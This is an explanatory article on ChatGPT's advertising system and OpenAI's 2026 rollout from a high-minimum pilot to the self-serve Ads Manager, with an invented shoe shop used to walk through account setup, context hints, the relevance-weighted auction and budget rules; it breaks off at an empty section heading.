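# OpenAI's self-serve tool for buying ChatGPT ads and its small-business advertisers

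## How online ads are bought and where they appear in ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, OpenAI began letting businesses in Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa buy ChatGPT ads themselves through Ads Manager, its website for creating, paying for and tracking ads. Businesses in the United States had been able to do so since May. In its announcement that day, *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI also put its ad revenue at an annualized rate of $1 billion and described small and medium-sized businesses as "a material share" of the business.

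OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT less than seven months earlier, on 9 February 2026, in the United States. It said the ads were meant to help pay for the free and low-priced versions of ChatGPT. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week.

### What an ad looks like

An ad usually appears below ChatGPT's answer, labeled as sponsored. It shows the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short text and an image. Clicking the ad opens the landing page, which the advertiser chooses. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the post that announced the test, includes a mock-up in which a user asks for help with a potluck dinner. An ad for a grocer's enchilada kit appears below the planning tips, with the kit's price and cooking time.

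ChatGPT shows only one advertiser at a time. The search-marketing company SE Ranking gave ChatGPT more than 50,000 commercial prompts in 20 subject areas and found ads on about 26% of them. According to Search Engine Land's *Study*, every ad appeared below the answer, and no two advertisers shared the space. Google often shows several advertisers on a page of search results. Because each ChatGPT answer has only one place, advertisers compete for it in an OpenAI auction that weighs relevance as well as price.

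OpenAI's system chooses each ad based on the conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's context hints, which are plain-language notes on the conversations where the ad may be relevant. If personalization is on, the system can also use the user's past chats and what ChatGPT has stored in memory about them. Users who turn personalization off still get ads, based only on the current chat. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, says personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

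OpenAI has since begun to try other formats. In September 2026, *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", where clicking an ad opens a chat with an automated agent that the advertiser sponsors. In October, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT generates a picture. The ad shows several images from one advertiser, which disappear when the user's image is ready.

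### Who sees ads

ChatGPT shows ads to people on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States. The more expensive plans, including Plus, Pro, and the plans for companies and schools, have no ads. Plus cost $20 a month and Pro cost $200 when Goldman (2026) reported on OpenAI's plans in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. In the United States, advertisers can also reach people who use ChatGPT without logging in, as Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* noted in May.

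OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It relies on the age in the account and, where available, a prediction based on signals such as the times of day a person uses ChatGPT and the topics they discuss. Minors it mistakes for adults could therefore still see ads. Adults on the Free plan can turn ads off without paying, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, including image generation.

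Among people who can see ads, those with lower incomes may see more of them. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a study published on 5 August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, used 91 simulated accounts to represent users of different incomes and ethnic groups. The researchers held more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT through these accounts and collected 3,602 ads. The odds of getting an ad fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, which compounds to roughly 18% for $10,000. The researchers could not say why, and they do not claim that OpenAI aims ads at poorer people. They collected about three ads per hundred conversations, far below SE Ranking's 26%. The two projects used different prompts, so SE Ranking's figure is better treated as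 a rate for shopping-like questions than for ChatGPT use in general.

### Conversations without ads

In January 2026, before the test began, OpenAI wrote that ads would not be eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, according to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, but kept its ban for sensitive conversations.

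Under the 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), whether an ad can appear depends on how personal the conversation is. OpenAI rules out ads where a user discusses a sensitive health condition affecting them, a relative or a close friend, and where a real person is in serious distress, for instance from grief, loneliness, the threat of losing a home or serious money trouble. It also rules out ads beside political campaigning, disasters and wars, gambling, weapons and sexual content, among other subjects. A passing mention does not necessarily rule out an ad. Under this wording, someone comparing blood-pressure monitors could see an ad, but someone writing about their father's heart failure should not.

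SE Ranking found ads in ChatGPT on 28.7% of its healthcare prompts and 28.8% of its news and politics prompts. In AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like version of search, the figures were 2.6% and 6.8%. These were commercial prompts (one was about newspaper subscriptions), so the results don't prove that OpenAI broke its rule on ads near health and politics, but they show that the rule doesn't keep all ads away from those topics.

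Separate rules limit what businesses may advertise, and these can easily affect small firms. OpenAI does not accept ads for alcohol, gambling or dating apps. A letting agent may not advertise a particular flat. Dentists, insurers and mortgage lenders in the United States need OpenAI's approval before they can advertise, and health advertising is generally not allowed outside the United States.

### OpenAI's two main promises

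OpenAI set out five principles for its ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads should support the company's mission, users should be able to control and avoid them, and OpenAI should put trust ahead of revenue and not try to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT. The other two principles are that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers do not see users' conversations.

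OpenAI explains the first promise by saying that the ads run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers, and that this model has no information about which ad a user is shown unless the user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu. Outsiders cannot inspect this arrangement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users, without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process, cannot tell whether OpenAI has subtly biased answers towards a product.

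Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the promise, such as one that puts the same questions to ChatGPT before and after a company starts advertising and counts how often the answers recommend that company. The available evidence is observational. SE Ranking found that ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of the answers above its ads, and named the brand in 4.44%. The corresponding citation figure for Google's AI Mode was 11.53%, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. Numbers this low make crude favouritism unlikely, but they can't rule out a slight push, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have named the same brands if they hadn't bought ads. Lurie and her colleagues found that the layout clearly separated the ads from the text of the answers, but this doesn't show whether advertising affects what the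 answers say.

Experiments on other systems show why the separation matters. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 AI models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the chatbot's operator gently encouraged it. Neither experiment tested ChatGPT's ad system, and OpenAI says it doesn't give the model ads or instructions to favour sponsors. But these experiments show that both can sway language models, so OpenAI's promise depends on keeping them away from the model.

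The second promise applies only to advertisers, since OpenAI's own system has to process the conversation to match an ad to it. Advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but not chats, names, email addresses or precise locations. If a user writes to an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees those messages and no others. Because advertisers cannot look up which conversations triggered an ad, they have trouble finding out why it appeared in the wrong ones.

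### What advertisers pay for

Two prices are standard in online advertising, and OpenAI uses both. CPM is the price for showing an ad 1,000 times. At a CPM of $20, a bakery that wants 50,000 showings pays $1,000. CPC is the price of one click. At a CPC of $4, the same $1,000 buys 250 clicks, however many showings it takes to get them. (The $4 is realistic: OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, in the edition for advertisers, recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click.)

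A conversion is the action the advertiser ultimately wants, such as an order or a sign-up. If 10 of those 250 people order a cake, the bakery has 10 conversions at a cost of $100 each. It may be able to afford that for wedding cakes, but it would lose money on cupcakes.

The two prices differ mainly in who bears the risk. The bakery pays under CPM even if nobody clicks, while OpenAI earns nothing under CPC until somebody does. Under CPC, the bakery still pays for visitors who click and then leave without buying.

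A seller's run rate is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $10 million in a month has a run rate of $120 million, even if it opened that same month. OpenAI's $1 billion is a run rate, not revenue earned over a full year. A single month of about $83 million would produce it.

### Salespeople, self-serve and the small buyer

In managed sales, an advertiser buys through OpenAI's sales staff, the Ads Solutions team. Advertising agencies and technology firms that work with OpenAI offer a similar service, with staff who plan and run the campaign. With self-serve, the business does this work itself in Ads Manager, without a salesperson or an agency.

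On 18 August 2026, in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), OpenAI said that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week, and that advertisers would at first have to buy them through its Ads Solutions team or a partner. Ads Manager, the self-serve tool, followed on 31 August. A German retail chain with an agency could therefore start a little earlier than a Berlin bicycle shop without one. When OpenAI opened the tool in the United States, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) noted that smaller businesses often cannot afford to hand their ad buying to a big agency.

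Self-serve also makes small advertisers worth having as customers. A salesperson's time costs about the same whether the client spends $500 or $500,000, so a platform that sells only through salespeople has to turn small clients away. A website can sell $500 of ads at almost no additional cost. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built their ad businesses on self-serve sales and depend on a very large number of small buyers as well as famous brands.

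Each small advertiser brings in little money. A shop that spends $500 a month brings in $6,000 a year, so a platform needs about 167,000 such shops to take in $1 billion. Goldman puts Google's ad revenue at $265 billion a year, and Axios reported in May that OpenAI's own goal is $100 billion by 2030. Big brands alone are unlikely to provide that much revenue.

Small advertisers also widen the range of ads. People ask ChatGPT about all kinds of things, and often the only useful ad is for a business that a national brand can't replace, such as a heating engineer in the user's town. More bidders mean more competition for each ad slot, which tends to raise its price.

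SE Ranking counted 1,159 advertisers in ChatGPT, and one of them, the financial comparison site BestMoney, accounted for 13.6% of all the ads. About one ad in seven was unrelated to the prompt. For example, the question about newspaper subscriptions brought up an ad for an electricity supplier. Search Engine Land attributes these mismatches to loose context hints, which guide the matching but don't control it. A shortage of suitable advertisers probably contributes too, since even a perfect matching system can't show a newspaper's ad if no newspaper has bought one.

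The number of advertisers has grown quickly. By 21 October 2026, more than 100,000 had run campaigns in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, though that count includes any business that ran one campaign and stopped.

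## February to April 2026: a pilot for large advertisers

OpenAI had a little over 600 advertisers in late March 2026, six weeks after it started showing ads. They could buy ads only through OpenAI's sales staff or a partner such as an advertising agency. OpenAI called this stage a pilot, and its terms kept small firms out.

OpenAI originally planned to start the pilot on 6 February. On 3 February it told participants that the date had moved to 9 February but gave no reason, according to Digiday's *‘Being very careful’*. Some marketers suspected that OpenAI wanted to wait out a Super Bowl campaign in which its rival Anthropic attacked the idea of ads in chatbots.

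### What it cost to take part

OpenAI asked advertisers to commit about $200,000. It confirmed the figure to the trade magazine Adweek, according to the online-advertising news site PPC Land (2026). A shop that spends $500 a month on ads would take 33 years to spend that much. Some firms reported requests for $100,000 to $125,000, as The Keyword noted, while clients of the search-advertising company Adthena were quoted $250,000. One ad buyer told Digiday that OpenAI had begun to mention figures as high as $1 million a month.

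These sums were commitments. OpenAI charged only for the ads it showed and was to return the rest, but until then the advertiser couldn't spend the money elsewhere. Ad-industry sources told CNBC that $200,000 to $250,000 was double the usual commitment for an experiment.

The CPM was $60, so $200,000 bought about 3.3 million showings. Other platforms charged far less. Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’* cites averages from Gupta Media of $4.82 on Facebook, $3.02 on TikTok and $39.19 on LinkedIn, which advertisers have long accepted as expensive. The argument for the high price was that people who ask ChatGPT about a product are often close to choosing one. Some early support came from Criteo, an advertising-technology company, which reported that at 500 American retailers, visitors from chatbots such as ChatGPT bought about 1.5 times as often as visitors from other referring sites. But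 that figure covers chatbot referrals in general, not people who clicked an ad, and Criteo was about to start selling ChatGPT ads itself.

Advertisers had to pay each time an ad was shown, which put off the many businesses that judge ads by the sales they bring in and prefer to pay per click. Phillip Thune, chief executive of Adthena, told Digiday that OpenAI had approached a growing number of Adthena's roughly 400 clients. Some agreed, but most declined because they didn't want to spend $250,000 to find out whether the price made sense for them.

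It would also have been hard to find out whether the ads led to sales. Participants got a weekly spreadsheet with the number of views and clicks, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI had no standard way to record whether somebody who saw an ad later bought anything. A brand that wants to be seen can accept that, but a small shop needs to know whether each $100 of advertising brings in more than $100 of profit. In May, OpenAI wrote in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that better measurement was one of the features advertisers had requested most during the pilot.

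Even businesses that could afford the pilot had trouble reaching OpenAI. To buy an ad, they had to exchange spreadsheets, emails and phone calls with OpenAI's representatives, according to EcomCrew's *ChatGPT Ads Are Expanding, but Advertisers Are Still Waiting on Results*. Of the 27 brands and agencies Digiday contacted around the time of the launch, only three had managed to speak with anyone at OpenAI. Other businesses could learn little from the pilot's participants, because OpenAI barred participants from discussing prices or results in public and wanted to approve their external materials in advance.

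### The first advertisers

Target was among the first advertisers in the pilot. It advertised its own goods and also brought in clients of Roundel, its advertising business. In its announcement, Target (2026) gave the example of a shopper who asks ChatGPT about countertop appliances and sees an ad for an air fryer. Adobe advertised its document software Acrobat Studio and its image generator Firefly.

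Much of the rest came through a few very large agency groups. WPP Media named Adobe, Ford, Mazda, Audible, the cleaning brand Mrs. Meyer's and the Swiss watchmaker Audemars Piguet among its participating clients. Omnicom placed more than 30 clients, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Begins Testing ChatGPT Ads With Omnicom, WPP, Others*, and Dentsu (2026) brought several from sectors including groceries, travel and software. Working with these agencies suited OpenAI's small sales team because one conversation could bring in dozens of advertisers, but such agencies rarely work for small businesses.

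On 2 March, Criteo became the first technology company to sell ads in the pilot, which let OpenAI reach Criteo's roughly 17,000 clients. This widened access for mid-sized online retailers but did little for the smallest. Criteo had its own minimum of $50,000, which it didn't cut to $10,000 until around the start of June, according to AdExchanger's *Cheaper ChatGPT Ads, Same Black Box; Google’s New AI Search Analytics* (2026).

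### Few ads, and a run rate of $100 million

OpenAI showed few ads in the first weeks of the pilot. Around 20 February, Adthena ran more than 500 prompts through ChatGPT and found ads on about 0.8% of the answers. On 20 March, CNBC reported that participants were frustrated because OpenAI was showing so few ads that they were unlikely to spend their budgets by the pilot's planned end that month and would learn less than they had hoped. OpenAI replied that the slow pace was intentional and that it wanted to refine the experience for users before expanding.

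The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ads had reached about 5% of ChatGPT's mobile users by mid-March, up from 1% at the start of the month. It also estimated that the number of ads served grew by about 600% over the same two weeks.

On 26 March, OpenAI said its American pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue. Babu (2026) covered the announcement for Reuters in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* and reported that the pilot had more than 600 advertisers. About 85% of users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw them on a given day.

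The $100 million was an annual run rate, and OpenAI had taken in much less. PPC Land put the amount at roughly $11.5 million, which is six weeks' worth of $100 million a year. That is probably too high, because it assumes that OpenAI earned money at the same pace in all six weeks, whereas Sensor Tower's estimates suggest that most of the ads ran near the end.

Divided among 600 advertisers, $11.5 million is about $19,000 each, less than a tenth of the $200,000 commitment. The comparison is rough because some advertisers had joined late or through partners with lower minimums. Still, it fits what CNBC's sources had said about budgets going unspent because too few ads were being shown.

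OpenAI also said on 26 March that nearly 80% of small and medium-sized businesses had signaled interest in ChatGPT ads. That is weak evidence of demand, because businesses can signal interest without committing to buy ads. OpenAI's plan to launch self-serve buying in April was more useful news for small firms.

### What changed in April

OpenAI extended the pilot to the end of April and cut the minimum to $50,000. The new figure comes from an executive with clients in the pilot, quoted on 10 April in Digiday's *OpenAI has quietly launched its ads manager*. The lower minimum opened the pilot to companies with substantial marketing budgets, but a shop that spends $500 a month would still have needed more than eight years to spend $50,000.

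The same article reported that a handful of advertisers had begun using a first version of Ads Manager. PPC Land dates the earliest tests to 11 March. These advertisers could now watch views and clicks in real time and adjust their campaigns without going through OpenAI or an agency. They could target ads by country and by describing suitable conversations in context hints, but not by age, interests or other audience traits. Digiday's *A closer look at OpenAI’s ads manager* found no estimates of audience size and no conversion tracking. The screen listed payment by click as "coming soon".

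The first Ads Manager was self-serve only for businesses that OpenAI had already let into the pilot. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* says the tool opened to advertisers worldwide on 15 April, but OpenAI told Digiday that month that it had not fully rolled out the tool. OpenAI gives 5 May as the start of open sign-up.

In the second half of April, OpenAI began letting some advertisers in the pilot pay by the click, with bids of $3 to $5, according to Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT*.

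### The fall in CPM

By mid-April some buyers were paying far less than $60 per thousand showings. The agency Jellyfish told Digiday that the base rate was still $60 but that its own average was closer to $45. An executive who bought through Criteo reported paying $25 to $35, and Ad Age reported prices as low as $15. The Next Web describes a leaked sales presentation in which StackAdapt, another technology partner, offered a price of $15 per thousand showings as early as 27 March.

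The often-quoted fall "from $60 to $25" therefore compares OpenAI's launch price with the lower end of what buyers were paying through a partner. ChatGPT did not yet have a live auction, so bidding did not cause the fall. Adthena's marketing chief, Ashley Fletcher, thought OpenAI was preparing for a wider auction and a global launch. Weak demand at $60 is another plausible explanation, given how many of Adthena's clients had refused. Both could be true, because a seller that wants many more buyers usually has to charge less. Netflix started selling ads in 2022 at a CPM of about $55 to $65, which similarly fell to $20 to $30 within a year.

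A lower CPM gets the buyer more showings for the same money and, if people click just as often, cheaper clicks. The table shows what $50,000 buys at the reported prices, assuming for illustration that 1% of showings lead to a click.

| CPM | Showings for $50,000 | Cost of one click |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 833,000 | $6.00 |
| $45 | 1.1 million | $4.50 |
| $25 | 2 million | $2.50 |
| $15 | 3.3 million | $1.50 |

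At $25, OpenAI had to show 2.4 times as many ads as at $60 to earn the same amount. It had room to show more, because most eligible users saw no ad on a given day. But more ads would also interrupt more conversations, and OpenAI had promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

Digiday argues that charging by the click lets OpenAI increase its revenue without having to keep CPMs high. At $5 a click, though, OpenAI needs five clicks per thousand impressions to match a $25 CPM, and at $3 it needs more than eight. With fewer clicks, it would earn more by continuing to charge for impressions.

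### Why the pilot could not grow large enough

Small businesses had been part of OpenAI's plans from the start. On the day the pilot began, Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's ad business, suggested in a podcast that they might one day create and run campaigns by prompting ChatGPT. But OpenAI designed the pilot to be cautious, with few advertisers, few ads and close control over both.

OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, on the way to its goal of $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the March run rate, the average advertiser was spending about $167,000 a year. OpenAI would need 15,000 such advertisers to bring in $2.5 billion a year, and 600,000 to bring in $100 billion.

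Average spending per advertiser could have risen, since advertisers were spending less than they had committed. But even if each spent $1 million a year, OpenAI would need 100,000 advertisers to reach its 2030 goal, and few companies can spend that much on a single new channel. OpenAI could not have handled nearly that many advertisers by email and telephone, and most of the businesses it still had to attract were smaller than its existing advertisers.

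Eric Seufert, an analyst at Heracles Media, also concluded in Digiday that the goal depended on small and medium-sized businesses, and therefore on self-serve. He added that ads managers follow a well-known design, so OpenAI had little reason to wait. Google launched its search ads with a self-serve tool in 2000, while Meta, Twitter and Snapchat sold ads directly for some time before adding one.

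A self-serve tool would remove the need for a salesperson, but not other obstacles such as OpenAI's $50,000 minimum, which a small firm might not have been able to afford. Thune expected Adthena's clients who had turned down the pilot to say yes once they no longer had to commit so much money in advance.

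## May 2026: the tool opens in the United States, and how a business buys an ad

On 5 May 2026, OpenAI opened a beta version of Ads Manager to "advertisers in the US" (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Official*, 2026) and dropped the $50,000 minimum. Businesses no longer needed an invitation to sign up. According to Axios, Asad Awan had told reporters about the end of the minimum the day before.

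OpenAI also let these new advertisers choose between paying per thousand impressions (CPM) and paying per click (CPC), as it had let some pilot participants do since late April. A shop could now try advertising on ChatGPT with $100 and pay only for clicks.

The tool still lacked several features when it opened. Awan promised measurement by outside companies and a way to pay per customer action but gave no firm dates for either, Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* reported. Daily budgets and local targeting arrived later that month, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads Manager gets daily budgets geo targeting and dynamic CTAs* (2026).

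An invented shop, Maple Street Running, illustrates how the tool works in late 2026. It sells running shoes online and from a store in Columbus, Ohio. Its owner, Maria, does her own marketing and wants to spend about $25 a day on ChatGPT ads.

### Opening the account

Maria signs in with her ChatGPT login. She enters her website's address, and Ads Manager uses the site to draft a first ad. She corrects the draft, builds a campaign around it, and enters her business details. She can also skip the draft and build everything by hand later. OpenAI's *Ads Manager Account Setup* describes both options. The drafting feature was probably added after the launch, since PPC Land (2026) did not mention it when listing the sign-up steps in May.

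The quick route can start a campaign sooner than a beginner expects, because ads made during sign-up can go live as soon as they pass review if billing and the rest of the account are in order. A first campaign may not let the advertiser choose a start date until it has been published. OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* tells businesses that need a particular date not to publish just to reach that setting. If Maria wants to wait for the spring running season, it is probably safest to add her credit card last. No ad can run before billing is complete, so she would have time to edit the dates.

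Maria cannot change the account's country, currency or time zone after sign-up, and would have to open another account to correct a mistake. The name she types at sign-up becomes the account name, the brand name that people see beside her ads, and the legal name that OpenAI uses for billing and verification. Since 25 September 2026 she has been able to edit these names separately, but a new brand name stops her ads until OpenAI approves it, and a new legal name restarts the review of her business.

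OpenAI then checks that the business is genuine. In May it verified the applicant's identity through the verification service Persona and then reviewed the account, according to Adthena's *ChatGPT Ads Manager BETA is here*. OpenAI told applicants that the process might take a few days because so many were signing up. The marketing agency Blue Compass applied on 7 May and waited until 19 May, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Ads & ChatGPT Ads Manager*. Blue Compass applied during the opening rush, so its wait is weak evidence of how long Maria would wait now.

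OpenAI also requires a website or public profile that clearly identifies the business and what it sells. An ad may not lead straight to a messaging chat. Maria can use her existing website, but a gardener who takes all his bookings through WhatsApp would need to set up a page first.

For billing, Maria enters the shop's name and address, an email address for invoices, and a credit card. The card should come from the same country as the account. OpenAI may place a temporary hold on it to check that it works, and her bank may show that hold for eight days or longer.

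### Which businesses OpenAI turns away

Running shoes are consumer goods, a category OpenAI has accepted from the start. Other small firms have to read the rules more carefully. The table is based on OpenAI's policy of 20 November 2026.

| OpenAI's rule | Main products and services |
|---|---|
| Accepts | Household and consumer goods, local services, travel and entertainment, digital products, education |
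| Accepts from licensed professionals in the US | Legal services |
| Decides case by case in the US: health | Dental and eye care, health insurance, hospitals, medical tests, dietary supplements, minor cosmetic procedures |
| Decides case by case in the US: finance | Bank accounts, credit cards, insurance, mortgages, personal loans, investing, financial planning |
| Bars | Alcohol, tobacco and vaping, cannabis, gambling for money, dating apps, sexual products, political ads, ads from government bodies, individual job and housing listings, counterfeit goods, diet pills, detox programs, health coaching, debt settlement, credit repair |

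Outside the United States, OpenAI bars ads for legal services, generally bars healthcare, and accepts financial services only with its approval.

The rules cover the landing page as well as the ad. OpenAI's example is an ad for food delivery that leads to a page offering alcohol delivery. By the same logic, a gift shop could lose an ad for hampers because its landing page also sells champagne. Maria can describe a shoe as light or well cushioned, but if she writes that it prevents shin splints, she is making a medical claim, which falls into a restricted category.

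A business that was ineligible in spring may be eligible now. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* counted four changes to OpenAI's ad rules between March and August, and reported that OpenAI did not accept ads for legal services. OpenAI lifted that ban for the United States the same month. In September it added a rule that lets it decline ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. A start-up with a rival AI assistant therefore can't count on approval, even if its ad breaks no other rule.

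### Campaign, ad group and ad

Every purchase has three levels, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. The campaign sets the goal, budget, dates and places. It contains one or more ad groups, each built around a theme. Each ad group holds the ads that people see.

Maria first picks her goal. She can pay per thousand views (CPM) or per click (CPC), and since June eligible advertisers have also been able to set the system to look for likely buyers. She chooses clicks. She can't change an existing campaign's goal, so she would need to create a new campaign to switch later. She targets the United States because she ships nationwide.

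An ad group should cover one kind of customer need. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of a plumber who separates emergency repairs from preventive maintenance. A customer with a leaking ceiling wants to know how soon the plumber can arrive, while one planning a boiler check wants to know the price. Maria makes one group for people buying their first running shoes and another for trail runners.

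Then she writes the ads. The title can have up to 50 characters and the text up to 100, according to OpenAI's *Ads*, a reference page for software developers. In May, OpenAI recommended about 16 characters for the title and 32 for the text, PPC Land reported. Maria's title, "Shoes for your first 5K", has 23 characters, and her text, "Free gait check. 30-day returns on worn pairs.", has 46.

Maria adds a square picture of a shoe. Since 26 October 2026 she has also been able to use four to six pictures in one ad, all of which must link to the same page. This format is still in beta. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* recommends linking to a relevant product page instead of the homepage, and writing several ads that each make a different point. Maria could write one about the gait check and another about the returns, then see which draws more clicks. Ads Manager may also offer to fill in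 a new draft with the existing title, description and image from her website, but it does not write new text with AI.

Her website also has to let OpenAI's crawler, OAI-AdsBot, open the landing page. If her web host blocks automated visitors, OpenAI can reject an ad that otherwise follows every rule.

### Context hints

Maria also adds context hints to each ad group. "Running shoes" is a poor hint because the ad and landing page already make the product clear. OpenAI gives a better example, "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K", which adds who the shoes are for and when they would be useful.

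With exact keyword targeting, which search advertisers have used for years, an advertiser picks a phrase such as "running shoes for beginners" and enters the auction when somebody searches for it. Context hints are looser because OpenAI's system weighs them with its other signals, and a hint doesn't guarantee the ad will appear in any particular conversation.

This suits the way people write to a chatbot. Someone might tell ChatGPT, "I've signed up for a charity run in October and I only own tennis shoes." An exact keyword such as "running shoes" or "5K" would miss that message, even though the person is a very good customer for Maria. The keyword "running shoes" would also match a request for help with a short story about a boy who steals running shoes, though the writer probably isn't shopping. A system that works from meaning can, at its best, get both cases right.

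Maria gives up some control for this flexibility. Hints "cannot enforce geographic limits, schedules, or exclusions", according to OpenAI guidance quoted in *How to write ChatGPT Ads context hints* by Lapis, which sells software for making ads. If Maria writes "not for professional athletes", professional athletes can still see the ad. If she writes "Columbus, Ohio", she tells the system where the shop is, but she has to use the campaign's location setting to keep the ad inside the city. OpenAI has a tool for keeping ads away from chosen phrases, but only for advertisers that qualify.

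Lapis puts the limit at 2,000 hints per ad group. Maria needs far fewer, and a long list of vague hints could make the group's theme less clear. She can't see the conversations that triggered her ads, so the practical way to compare two sets of hints is to put them in separate ad groups and look at each group's totals.

Paying by the click also partly protects her while she learns to write hints, because few people click on an ad that doesn't fit their question.

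### The auction

When several ads could appear below an answer, OpenAI chooses among them with what it calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid. OpenAI also considers how well each ad fits.

OpenAI has not published its formula or the weights in it. The textbook version multiplies each bid by a relevance number to get a score:

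score = maximum bid × relevance

The highest score wins. The winner then pays the lowest price per click that would still have matched the runner-up:

price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose a big sportswear chain competes with Maria's shop for the charity runner's attention. The chain bids more, but its ad is about a general sale.

| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score |
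|---|---|---|---|
| A, the chain | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B, Maria's shop | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Maria wins, although she bid $2 less. If the runner clicks, she pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50.

To beat Maria's score of 2.4, the chain could bid more than $6 at its present relevance, or it could write a better ad for beginners. If the new ad raised its relevance to 0.5, its $5 bid would score 2.5 and win, at a price of 2.4 ÷ 0.5 = $4.80. A small advertiser has a chance because a precise ad can make up for a low bid. Large advertisers can write precise ads too, though, and they can afford more people to do it.

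OpenAI doesn't necessarily lose money by choosing the lower bid. If relevance mainly reflects how likely people are to click, Maria's ad gets twice as many clicks as the chain's, and two clicks at $2.50 bring in as much as one at the chain's full $5. The real system probably weighs more than the chance of a click, since OpenAI says it considers "expected relevance and outcomes" and aims to provide value for both advertisers and users. Advertisers can't check how it balances these factors.

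In the textbook auction, Maria's best bid is what a click is worth to her, which is $3. Bidding $4 would not have changed the $2.50 she paid, because the runner-up sets the price. It would only win her more auctions, some at more than $3. This advice holds when one advertiser gets the space. The Keyword's *ChatGPT ads* reports that OpenAI is testing ads that group several advertisers together, and pricing several places at once can be more complicated.

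How much a click is worth to Maria depends on her profit per sale and the share of visitors who buy. If she makes $40 on a pair of shoes and one visitor in ten buys, a click is worth $4. If only one in twenty buys, it is worth $2, and OpenAI's recommended starting bid of $3 to $5 would probably be too high for her. The recommendation is a guide to winning auctions and does not account for an advertiser's profit margin.

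In May, OpenAI set the default maximum for CPM campaigns at $60, the same as the pilot's fixed price. In an auction, though, an advertiser who left the default in place could pay much less if competition was weak.

Since then OpenAI has added automated bidding, called "Maximize results", and made it the default for eligible new ad groups. It sets the bids and tries to get as many clicks or other results as the budget allows. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* says it does not guarantee any particular cost per click. If Maria keeps the default, she saves some work, but her $3 limit no longer applies and only the budget caps her spending. With a thin profit margin, she should probably keep the limit by selecting "Manual: Max bid" instead.

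### What $25 a day buys

The smallest daily budget in the United States is $25, and other currencies have their own minimums. There is no minimum period, so Maria can stop after a few days, having risked much less than $50,000.

Maria's $25 daily budget is an average over a week that runs from Sunday to Saturday in the account's time zone. OpenAI may charge her up to twice the budget in a single day ($50) and up to seven times the budget in a week ($175), according to OpenAI's *Daily budgets*.

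At $3 to $5 a click, $25 a day buys five to eight clicks, and 35 to 58 over a full week. If every click cost $2.50, as in the auction against the chain, she would get 10 a day.

Because the limit is weekly, spending can be uneven from day to day. If Maria's ads use up $50 on each of Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, only $25 remains for the next four days. The ads may then stop until Sunday, even though Ads Manager still marks the campaign as active. A shop that does most of its business on Saturdays could have no ads running that day.

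If an advertiser changes her budget during the week, OpenAI recalculates the weekly limit for the time remaining. The daily limit is based on the highest budget she has set that day. If she raises her budget from $25 to $40 on a Wednesday and lowers it back an hour later, OpenAI could still charge her up to $80 for that day, twice the higher budget.

The daily budgets OpenAI introduced in May were fixed caps until 27 July, when a weekly average replaced them, as Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Manager Budget Changes, New Features, API & Ad Formats* reported. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ad budgets lose fixed daily caps* criticized OpenAI's notice for giving no limit for a single day. OpenAI's help page now gives a limit of twice the average daily budget, which matches Google's rule.

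Maria could instead set a total for the whole campaign, say $300. OpenAI recommends that newcomers start with a daily budget so they can see results before committing to a total, but it also describes the total as the stricter control on spending. If Maria can't afford to lose more than $300, the total looks like the better choice, because a daily budget with no end date renews every week until she pauses it. She can later switch the campaign to a daily budget, but she can't switch it back.

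### Review and going live

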